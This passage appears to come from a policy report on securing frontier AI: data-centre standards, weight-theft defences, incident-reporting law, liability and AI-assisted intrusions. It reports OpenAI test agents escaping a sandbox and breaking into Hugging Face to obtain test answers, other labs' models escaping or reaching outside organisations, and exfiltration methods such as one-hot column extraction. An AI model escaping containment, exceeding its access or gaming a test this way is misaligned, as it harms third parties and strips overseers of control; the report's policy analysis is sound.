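The access zone handles far more than it does in a supercomputer, because the public sends requests to it and the models fetch outside data through it. Customers may also share accelerators. If the operator doesn't clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read data left by the previous one.

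Guo and Tomlinson also warn that sabotage could look like ordinary hardware failure. At a very large site, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and some defective chips give wrong answers without raising an error. If a saboteur altered a few results in a long training run, they could be mistaken for these faults.

The draft's recommendations are too general for a builder to use as a specification. It advises owners to check every request, log activity, use hardware that verifies software before running it, and require human approval for critical actions. The draft acknowledges that there are no established standards for AI data centres yet, and it leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the staff and the supply chain to separate work.

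A state attacker may well begin with the parts that the draft leaves out. Someone who can switch off the cooling, for example, can do serious damage without stealing the model weights. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to builders, lists control systems that outsiders can manipulate among the reasons data centres attract foreign adversaries. It adds that US agencies have warned of state-sponsored hackers placing themselves in infrastructure networks to prepare for future attacks.

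### The SL5 standard, stream by stream

The most detailed plan so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from leading AI developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March, covers only measures that need years of preparation. They are written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The standard is meant to resist an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and techniques years ahead of anything publicly known.

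**Network.** The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that each occupy a single site. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave.

To make the theft of a two-terabyte model take at least two years, a developer would have to limit data leaving the enclave to about 63 kilobits per second, because a thief could shrink the weights to half a terabyte by rounding them. At four bytes per token, that allows about 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 40 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. The standard suggests saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or by moving data-heavy work into the enclave. It doesn't specify a limit, and the method fails if users need output at a rate that would let a thief copy the model within the chosen time.

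The limit also conflicts with how companies now train models. Microsoft connects distant data centres by dedicated fibre to train one model together. The standard forbids network links between enclaves, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training could work with one such exchange a day.

The data centre's builder follows the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, normally windowless and shielded against radio signals. People enter through two interlocking doors, and no wireless devices are allowed inside. The racks that hold the model weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

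An accelerator normally takes instructions from the server's main processor, called the host, which can also read the accelerator's memory. The standard requires accelerators that protect the model's weights from a hacked host. When encrypted data arrives, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to its memory before decrypting the data and computing on it. It then encrypts the results before restoring access. The accelerator must also encrypt its links to other chips, reject unsigned code and detect physical tampering.

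Current chips don't offer this level of protection. On Nvidia's Blackwell, memory isolation depends on the protected environment in the host's processor, and Nvidia doesn't claim that the design resists physical attacks, the weakness that TEE.fail exploited. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that confidential computing protects data as it moves but gives less protection to weights already in an accelerator's memory, where serving software keeps them in large blocks and reads them in a predictable order. The paper proposes scattering and shuffling the blocks so that a thief who copies the memory can't easily reassemble the model.

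A hacked host could also misuse operations that the accelerator allows, for example to steal the model's weights. Multiplying a table of weights by a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one column of the table, so repeating this for every column returns the whole table. The standard suggests having the accelerator accept operations only in an approved order, or combining many steps into one program that experts have checked.

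**Personnel.** The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, each with deeper background checks and closer monitoring than the one below. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. This rule may be hard to apply because every computer on the SL5 network, including those in a remote research office, has to be in such a room. A laboratory with 500 researchers would have to clear most of them to the top level or escort them all day. Clearing that many would greatly enlarge the group that a foreign agency could try to recruit from.

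**Supply chain.** The owner keeps an inventory of suppliers, passes its requirements down to their subcontractors, and inspects components with methods such as X-rays. Under the standard, the supply chain includes incoming data, so the owner holds text, images and code in a separate area until software has screened them for poisoning and jailbreaks, and a person reviews what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that today's screening isn't good enough against a sophisticated attacker, which agrees with the evidence on filters and adaptive attacks.

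### A site that only runs finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a simpler data centre that would run trained models at SL5 but do no training. It would need far fewer features, so attackers would have fewer to target.

RAND's design divides the site into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes. A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. One diode could carry requests to the model and another could carry answers away, so an intruder on the request side would never receive a reply through the same link. The outgoing diode would still need a speed limit, because a hacked model server could hide pieces of the weights in its answers.

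The parts exchange data under formally verified protocols, which have mathematical proofs like seL4's. RAND extends the method from the overall concept down to the circuits.

The site has few outside connections, its software is fixed, and hardly anyone may enter. These restrictions rule out a public chatbot whose maker changes the software every week, as well as an agent that browses the web. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

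RAND considers the necessary technology proven, whereas Thiergart and colleagues found that today's accelerators don't meet their requirements. The difference may be that RAND's site would run fixed software and allow very little physical access, so it would depend less on each chip's own defences. But RAND's next step is detailed design and prototypes, so nobody has yet shown that a complete site could resist a state attacker.

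### New or old, private or public

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, written with input from 21 experts, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. For example, a continuous shield is hard to put around a hall full of running machines. A retrofit makes most sense for a small inference site in a building that already has thick walls, guards and its own power, such as some government facilities.

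Owners who can't rebuild a data centre can still harden it. FAI recommends isolating the management network, vetting firmware suppliers and planning the response to a stolen or altered checkpoint. These steps won't stop a top-priority state operation, but they make the site harder for everyone else to attack. They also don't protect copies of model weights kept outside the data centre. *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, mentions that some weights are still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

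Securing a training site is more valuable than securing an inference site because it protects the model from the beginning, along with the methods used to make it. A training site is also much harder to isolate, since researchers constantly change the code. In a weight enclave, they couldn't write and run code interactively, and staff would have to test and sign every program before it ran. The standard eases this by letting experiments that don't need the weights run elsewhere on the SL5 network. Even so, if only one developer adopted the standard, it would probably fall behind its competitors.

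One argument for public money, made by Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, is that a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model. Nevo proposes that the US defence or energy department pay for or run small inference-only pilots, followed by full sites that the government owns and runs with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, also want the US government to treat the security of leading developers as its own responsibility.

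Governments have tools that companies can't get by themselves, including security clearances, classified warnings and encryption devices reserved for state secrets. But public ownership doesn't guarantee security, and IAPS notes that foreign hackers often breach even high-security government systems. Public ownership would also give one government physical control of the most capable models, which their developers and other countries may not accept.

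In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked AI security work by importance and put more weight on cooperation than on any single device. They placed sharing information about threats and incidents second, confidential computing fourth, public–private partnerships sixth, tamper-proof hardware for weights eighth and formal verification ninth. Their list of cost-effective projects began with a shared library of guidance and specifications for elite attack tests. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests.

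Cost estimates are few and lack detail. Nevo puts full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars, without a breakdown. Much of that would presumably buy chips, power and land that any large AI site needs, so the added cost of security can't be worked out from the total. The SL5 standard and the NIST draft give neither prices nor construction times. A pilot would be the cheapest way to measure the added cost, provided its builders published the security costs separately.

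Location also affects the risk. IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permitting to push many data centres outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may target such sites to harm a rival. Shielded racks and slow outgoing links don't protect against an attacker who only wants to destroy the site.

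### Working back from the end of 2029

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, without a special effort, SL5 will arrive only after AI can do AI research by itself.

The table works backwards from the opening of a new training site in December 2029. All the lead times are illustrative assumptions, and a builder should replace them with quotes from suppliers.

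| Step | Assumed lead time | Must start by |
|---|---|---|
| Test the site and repair what fails | 6 months | June 2029 |
| Install and inspect the equipment | 6 months | December 2028 |
| Construct the shielded building and its power supply | 18 months | June 2027 |
| Choose the site, design it and obtain permits | 6 months | December 2026 |
| Make the chips, from final design to delivery | 12 months | December 2027 |
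| Design new security features into the chips | 24 months | December 2025 |
| Vet the people who will handle the equipment | 12 months | December 2027 |
| Set up the vetting programme | 12 months | December 2026 |

On these assumptions, the builder has no spare time. If permits take a year instead of six months, the opening slips to mid-2030. The date for adding new features to the chips has already passed, so the site would depend on whatever features its supplier had planned. According to the standard, customers can't influence a chip after its makers have finished the design, and security features take years to develop. A builder that can't get suitable chips could restrict the ones it has to programs that experts have checked in advance, or accept a lower level of protection until the next generation of chips.

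Before construction begins, the designer must also decide how much shielding the site needs and how far apart its power and cooling systems must be. The table excludes the time needed for any new law that would let companies use government vetting.

The end of 2029 looks late given the Task Force's own forecast. The Task Force wants SL5 mainly to protect a developer that is close to automating AI research, and the standard cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. A small inference site could open sooner. If the project started now, it could finish in December 2028, assuming six months for design, nine to convert an existing building, three to install equipment and six for tests. Nevo suggests that such sites could also secure a model in an emergency, if its dangers become clear only after training. Governments should therefore begin with one or two small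 inference sites, while developers press chip makers for the features a training site will need.

### Tests before the weights arrive

A site should pass its tests with dummy weights before it receives the real ones, because a later failure could be permanent. The tests in the table are based on the standard's requirements and FAI's advice on management networks.

| Test | Required result | What it can miss |
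|---|---|---|
| Take over an enclave's software and try to send the dummy weights out | Total outgoing data stays below the hardware limit | An employee with a disk |
| Attack a sample of accelerators from their hosts | The host can't read protected memory, attestations are valid, and unsigned firmware doesn't run | Tampering with a few chips outside the sample |
| Measure the shielding of the racks that will hold weights | 100 decibels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz | Damage after the test |
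| Set off alarms at unexpected hours | Guards arrive within 5 minutes, or 15 if the material is in approved locked containers | Someone with permission to be there |
| Take over one server and try to reach the management network | No connection succeeds | A stolen administrator's login |

Testing a sample of chips shows whether the design works, but it is a poor way to find sabotage. If an attacker has altered 10 of the 100,000 accelerators in a delivery and inspectors test 300 at random, they have about a 3% chance of testing any of the altered ones. The owner therefore also needs control over the chips' journey from the factory and tamper detection that works on every chip.

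The most demanding test is a realistic attack. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which US intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems using unknown flaws, break-ins, deception and employees' credentials. These hackers come closer to a state attacker than any commercial tester, although a foreign agency may have methods they lack. A site that fails the test should stay closed until the hackers repeat the attack and it no longer works.

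Customers and foreign governments can't observe a data centre's security for themselves. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining hardware attestations with tamper-evident cameras and entry records, so that outsiders can check a site's condition. The SL5 standard bans cameras from protected rooms because they could be used for spying, so a site would need an exception or would have to film only the doors.

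### Questions the designers leave open

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private background checks can ever be enough. A company can interview referees and search public records, but it can't see what an intelligence agency knows about an applicant. Laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff, and the Task Force hasn't settled how to vet foreign citizens to the same standard. If only governments can vet staff well enough, a purely private SL5 site isn't possible.

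They are also unsure about encrypted links between sites. The standard requires two encryption devices in a row from different makers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Each should block all data if it breaks, so a link with more devices will stop more often. It is unclear how to add spares without opening a way around the encryption, or whether even two devices would hold against the most capable states.

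For now, the standard lets a company's own security chief declare a site secure, and its drafters question whether that gives meaningful assurance. A security chief who refused approval would be going against their employer and could leave billions of dollars of equipment idle. An outside inspector would face less pressure, but there is no agreed SL5 standard to inspect against yet.

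## Setting security rules and enforcing them

An outside inspector needs a standard to check a developer against and a legal right of access. Both usually depend on governments. But companies already lose money when someone breaks into their systems, so anyone arguing for rules has to explain why that incentive isn't enough.

### Why companies may spend too little

Suppose a developer could spend £2 million a year to cut its annual chance of a serious break-in from 5% to 1%. A break-in would cost the developer £20 million, and its customers and other people another £80 million. The spending reduces the developer's own expected loss by 4% of £20 million, or £800,000, so the developer has no financial reason to pay. It reduces the total expected loss by £4 million, so the public would gain if the developer paid. Economists call the £80 million an externality, a cost that falls on people outside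 the decision.

A fine can change the developer's decision. To be worthwhile, the security spending has to save the developer another £1.2 million a year, so the fine for a break-in has to be at least £30 million. If the authorities catch only one case in four, the fine has to be at least £120 million.

Customers cannot reward careful companies because they cannot tell which ones are careful. Even a provider may not know that thieves are reading its customers' prompts, as the Dragos experiment showed. A supplier that spends nothing on keeping its security promises can charge less than one that spends money to keep the same promises.

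This applies to some kinds of security more than others. Developers already have strong reasons to protect their model weights, and a bank buying an AI service can insist on an audit. Regulators don't know how much companies should spend on security either, and a detailed rule can keep companies paying for a defence that attackers have learned to bypass. Rules help most where outsiders bear the losses and buyers can't check the security themselves.

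### What binds whom in December 2026

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main security and reporting duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Their developers, if they offer the models in the EU | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure; report serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly makers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Resist poisoning, evasion and other attacks | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
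| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws within 24 hours; design securely and supply updates | Reporting from 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that handle personal data in the EU | Keep data secure; report most breaches within 72 hours | Since 25 May 2018 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers only if they volunteer | Strengthen government systems; set up early access to models | Since 2 June 2026 |
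| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | Since 1 January 2026 |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The new dates in the table come from the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include its cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems.

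Developers of general-purpose models got no such delay. The European Commission's AI Office can now demand their documents, evaluate their models and fine them. The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Failing to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

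The Cyber Resilience Act covers ordinary software as well as AI. A manufacturer that learns of an attack on a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. The Act largely exempts volunteers who write free software, so the maker of a television that contains curl, rather than Stenberg, has to supply the update.

In the US, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model. The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence. It also created Gold Eagle, the voluntary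 clearinghouse for software flaws. Companies that share threat information have relied on legal protection from a 2015 law. In September, Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) warned that the law would expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it.

SB 53 largely holds each company to its own promises, which makes it weaker against companies that promise little. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and Brookings explains that it must describe how they protect unreleased weights. CalMatters (2025) reports fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue, which makes $1 million in sales about every 18 minutes. The EU's 3% fine would equal about 11 days of its sales.

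The insurer with the claims assistant mainly has to comply with data protection law. If it also uses AI to set individuals' health premiums in the EU, that system is high-risk, and the insurer has until December 2027 to prepare.

### Standards an auditor could test against

An auditor checking compliance with a rule such as "manage access appropriately" has to guess what the lawmakers meant. Technical standards are supposed to turn such rules into ones an auditor can easily check, such as "no more than 20 people can copy the weights", but the AI standards finished so far mostly don't do this.

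| Standard | What an auditor could check | Finished? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a company has a working process for managing AI | Yes, 2023 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Whether a developer meets the security goal it set for itself | Yes, 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Whether a system has a baseline of security measures, from design to disposal | Yes |
| European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI (prEN 18282) | Whether a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements | Still a draft when the EU extended the deadline |
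| NIST's Cyber AI Profile and SP 800-239 | Little yet; both offer general guidance | Drafts |
| SL5 standard | Measurable limits, such as 100 decibels of shielding | First draft |

The European standard matters most for enforcement. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that write these standards, announced exceptional measures in autumn 2025 to speed up the work. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that lawmakers still postponed the high-risk duties so that the necessary standards could be in place first.

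Delaying the requirements was reasonable, since companies can't prepare for a test that hasn't been written. But the delay gives the makers of high-risk systems 16 more months in which the Act doesn't require them to protect those systems against poisoning or evasion. Once a standard is finished, it also needs regular revision. Several of the defences that adaptive attackers broke in 2025 would have passed a 2024 standard that required a defence against a fixed list of jailbreaks.

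### Who reported the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. Its researchers had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. Agents built on the models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

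| Date in 2026 | Source | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems; it didn't know whose |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 27 and 30 July | Hugging Face | A detailed timeline, then corrections about which outside groups were involved |
| 10 August | California's emergency office | The break-in hadn't met the threshold for a report under SB 53 |
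| 14 October | Euronews | The EU had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | The state was suing OpenAI |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected, stopped and disclosed the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. According to KQED, Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A law that requires reports only from developers would have produced no report until OpenAI made that connection.

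SB 53 didn't require a report even afterwards. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* explains why (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires that a model used deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Each of these conditions can be disputed, and a company can't tell whether the last one is met without the investigation that a report should prompt. New York and Illinois define reportable incidents in the same words.

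The state would not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena found that the law requires little more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI voluntarily published more than that. The public might have learned nothing, because California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports (statute text at Counsel Stack). The state will publish only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). However, large developers must send California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel for sending them. A summary could have warned officials about the tests if OpenAI had foreseen the danger in its assessment.

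OpenAI now wants a stricter law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of the escapes triggered SB 53.

The EU's wider definition worked somewhat better. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the break-in, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that it was reportable under the Act but that later incidents may not be. The question soon arose with another incident, known as "RubyGems". The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it, although the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

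The EU AI Office then requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, so the requests may also test its scope.

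Arnold and Llerena propose that states require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with security failures and unexpected hacking or biological abilities. Officials would also get the power to investigate. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice during the emergency and a full account later. The Hugging Face case supports this two-stage approach. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports that the company's first notice left open whether customers were affected, and that later versions corrected the length of the attack and the role of third parties. A law that punished errors in the first notice would have encouraged the company to say nothing.

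The number of known incidents suggests that wider reporting would not overwhelm officials. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the attorney general calls the break-in one of "80 known incidents". Even if all 80 had happened in one year, that would be fewer than two reports a week.

The case also showed that safeguards against hacking can obstruct the people investigating an attack, a problem that reporting rules don't solve. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own computers (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Any rule that requires developers to block hacking requests should therefore also require a quick way to exempt verified investigators.

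### The breach reported to Spain's regulator

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a personal data breach apparently carried out with an AI agent. *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* reports that the agent, which used a well-known language model, searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then found flaws in the application by itself, which let it open invoices and change personal data.

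The agency cautioned that it had not yet analysed the information, which came from the organisation that suffered the attack. The use of a particular model doesn't mean that anyone had compromised the model or its maker, and one case doesn't establish a trend.

This report reached a regulator under a law that doesn't mention AI agents. Reporting under data protection law depends on whether someone gained access to personal data or altered it, which the victim can often establish within days. It doesn't depend on whether a model deceived anyone. The weakness is that the victim may know only what is in the logs and may be unable to name the attacker. The model's maker could search its own records for the same activity, but it may never hear of the case.

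Reports from victims and developers therefore work best together, and comparing them lets a regulator estimate how many incidents it is missing. Suppose that in one year developers report 40 incidents and victims report 30, with 10 appearing in both sets. Developers have reported a third of the incidents that victims reported. If they also report a third of all incidents, the true total is 40 × 3 = 120, and the regulator has heard of only 60. This estimate assumes that the two groups find incidents independently. If both tend to find the most visible incidents, the true total is higher.

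### Liability and insurance

A regulator can't list every way an AI system might do harm, but courts can deal with harm nobody predicted, because the injured party only has to show what happened and who was at fault.

California is suing OpenAI and wants a court to make the company change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled people about their safety. He calls the company a "public nuisance", an old legal category for conduct that endangers the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

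The two sides disagree mainly about what OpenAI should have expected. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's point that other labs have the same problem could help the state, since a known problem is easier to foresee. No court has ruled on this. Criminal law is poorly suited to the case because US computer crime law generally requires intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

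The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it is put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it.

Liability deters only companies that victims can identify and that can pay the damages. A backdoor may leave no sign of who planted it, and a patient whose notes leak may never learn which of the companies that handled them was responsible. A firm with £10 million can't pay £100 million in damages, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other £90 million of harm.

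Insurance can help with that last problem. If a law requires a firm to carry £100 million of cover, the insurer has a reason to inspect the firm and charge it more for bad security. Cyber insurers already do this for ordinary computer systems, for instance by refusing cover to firms without multifactor authentication.

AI risks are harder to insure because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing £1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about £10 million a year, and the chance of paying more than £20 million is below 0.2%. If all the firms use one model and a single flaw would hit them together, the expected payment is the same, but there is a 1% chance in any year of owing £1 billion. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked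 US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some policies. Insurers could enforce good security when they cover small, separate losses, but a government would probably have to back cover for the largest ones.

### Tests, inspections and purchasing

The AI Office can require a developer to submit to an evaluation, whereas the US government can only request one. Even so, the Office says that technical discussions with companies remain its main tool and that it will use formal powers where those discussions fall short, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

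Its small staff gives it another reason to be selective. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that enforces these rules. If each evaluation took four people three months, the unit could complete 36 a year by doing nothing else. It also has help from 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says that enforcement also depends on whether national governments give their own authorities enough staff.

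Governments can also set security conditions when they buy from firms. This needs no new law and affects only firms that want the contract. The US defence department does this for ordinary cybersecurity. Under a scheme it began phasing into contracts in November 2025, many suppliers must meet 110 security requirements, and some need an outside assessment. In 2024, the department estimated that the assessment and its paperwork would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years, and a larger firm about $118,000. These figures exclude the cost of meeting the security requirements.

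The two fees are nearly the same, so the burden on a small firm is far heavier. For a supplier with $2 million in revenue, $35,000 a year is 1.75% of sales. For one with $2 billion, the slightly higher fee is 0.002%. A buyer can reduce the difference by accepting one certificate for many contracts and by requiring outside assessment only where a failure would do serious harm.

| Tool | Enforcement record | Cost to small firms | Staff needed |
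|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | None by themselves; they support the other tools | Low if written for small firms | Technical drafters and auditors |
| Mandatory tests and inspection | EU powers since August 2026; information requests by October | Low if limited to the largest developers | The most specialised: hackers, biologists, engineers |
| Incident reports | Years of practice in data protection; SB 53 missed the Hugging Face case | Low per report | Few to collect reports, more to investigate |
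| Liability | California's suit is pending | Nothing until a claim, then possibly ruin | Lawyers and courts, often for years |
| Insurance | Long for ordinary hacking, short for AI | A yearly premium | Mostly private |
| Procurement | Established for defence suppliers | About $35,000 a year in the defence example | Accredited assessors |

Data protection law has been enforced the longest, and its record shows how much work enforcement takes. Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) received 30,931 complaints in 2025. apd.cat's *A 64% increase in leak claims* (2026) reports that this was 64% more than the year before, and that fines for the year totaled €48.1 million. Most of these complaints had nothing to do with AI, but the same agency will also have to handle breaches by AI agents.

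On this evidence, wider incident reporting should come first, because it costs companies little and would show inspectors where to look. Mandatory tests should be limited at first to the few developers whose models could do the most damage, because skilled testers are scarce.

### The dispute over a US federal law

Congress has passed no general law on the security of advanced models, and the main proposals differ over who could stop a dangerous one.

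In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring leading developers to assess their risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside their companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

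Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill, which Politico published in October. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) lists their objections. The bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

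David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). An established developer can spread the cost of inspectors and long waits over billions in sales, while a newcomer can't. Anthropic would gain if the rules kept competitors out, so the charge deserves a serious answer. A revenue or computing threshold would spare small firms, though not a well-funded rival just crossing it. The tests could also be necessary even if they burden newcomers. The October bill raises a different suspicion, that a company wrote lenient rules for itself and tried to remove stricter ones.

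Other politicians think any such plan concedes too much. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents (Fortune, 2026). In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced development. Supporters argue that inspections can't be trusted when a system is more capable than its inspectors. The main objection, stated in the title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), is that the bill's definition covers systems people already use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

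A ban would require much of the same oversight as Amodei's plan. Officials would have to know what each developer was training, test it for the forbidden traits, and have people inside or near the laboratory who could tell when the answers were wrong. Supporters of either law therefore have a reason to fund the testers and investigators now.

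## Preparing essential services and public agencies for attack and failure

Rules and inspections will not stop every attack, and computer systems also fail without being attacked. Resilience is the ability to keep a service going through a failure and restore it afterwards, which limits the harm the failure does.

An organisation can protect its data during a cyberattack and still fail to keep its services running. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) describes an attack that the Commission detected on 22 October 2026. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly, but payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements were reportedly disrupted for more than ten days. Some of the disruption probably came from the Commission's own response, because it had taken several services offline to protect them. A water company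 couldn't respond in the same way, because it has to keep its pumps running while it investigates.

### What AI models have done in real intrusions

The Commission's attackers reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source program released in July 2026 for testing networks. CISA calls such programs agentic offensive frameworks. The user sets a goal, and the program's AI agents pursue it with hacking tools, often against many targets at once. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that ARTEX disappeared from GitHub on 8 October after complaints of abuse. By late November, a search had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and 90% of them had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

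State espionage is the best-documented use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. In October 2026, the China-based group Vapor Panda used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to CrowdStrike findings summarised in Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026). Reports differ on how many of these attacks succeeded. The headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) gives 140 compromised targets, but The Hacker News reports that the attackers planted malware at nine. The two counts probably use different definitions of a compromise.

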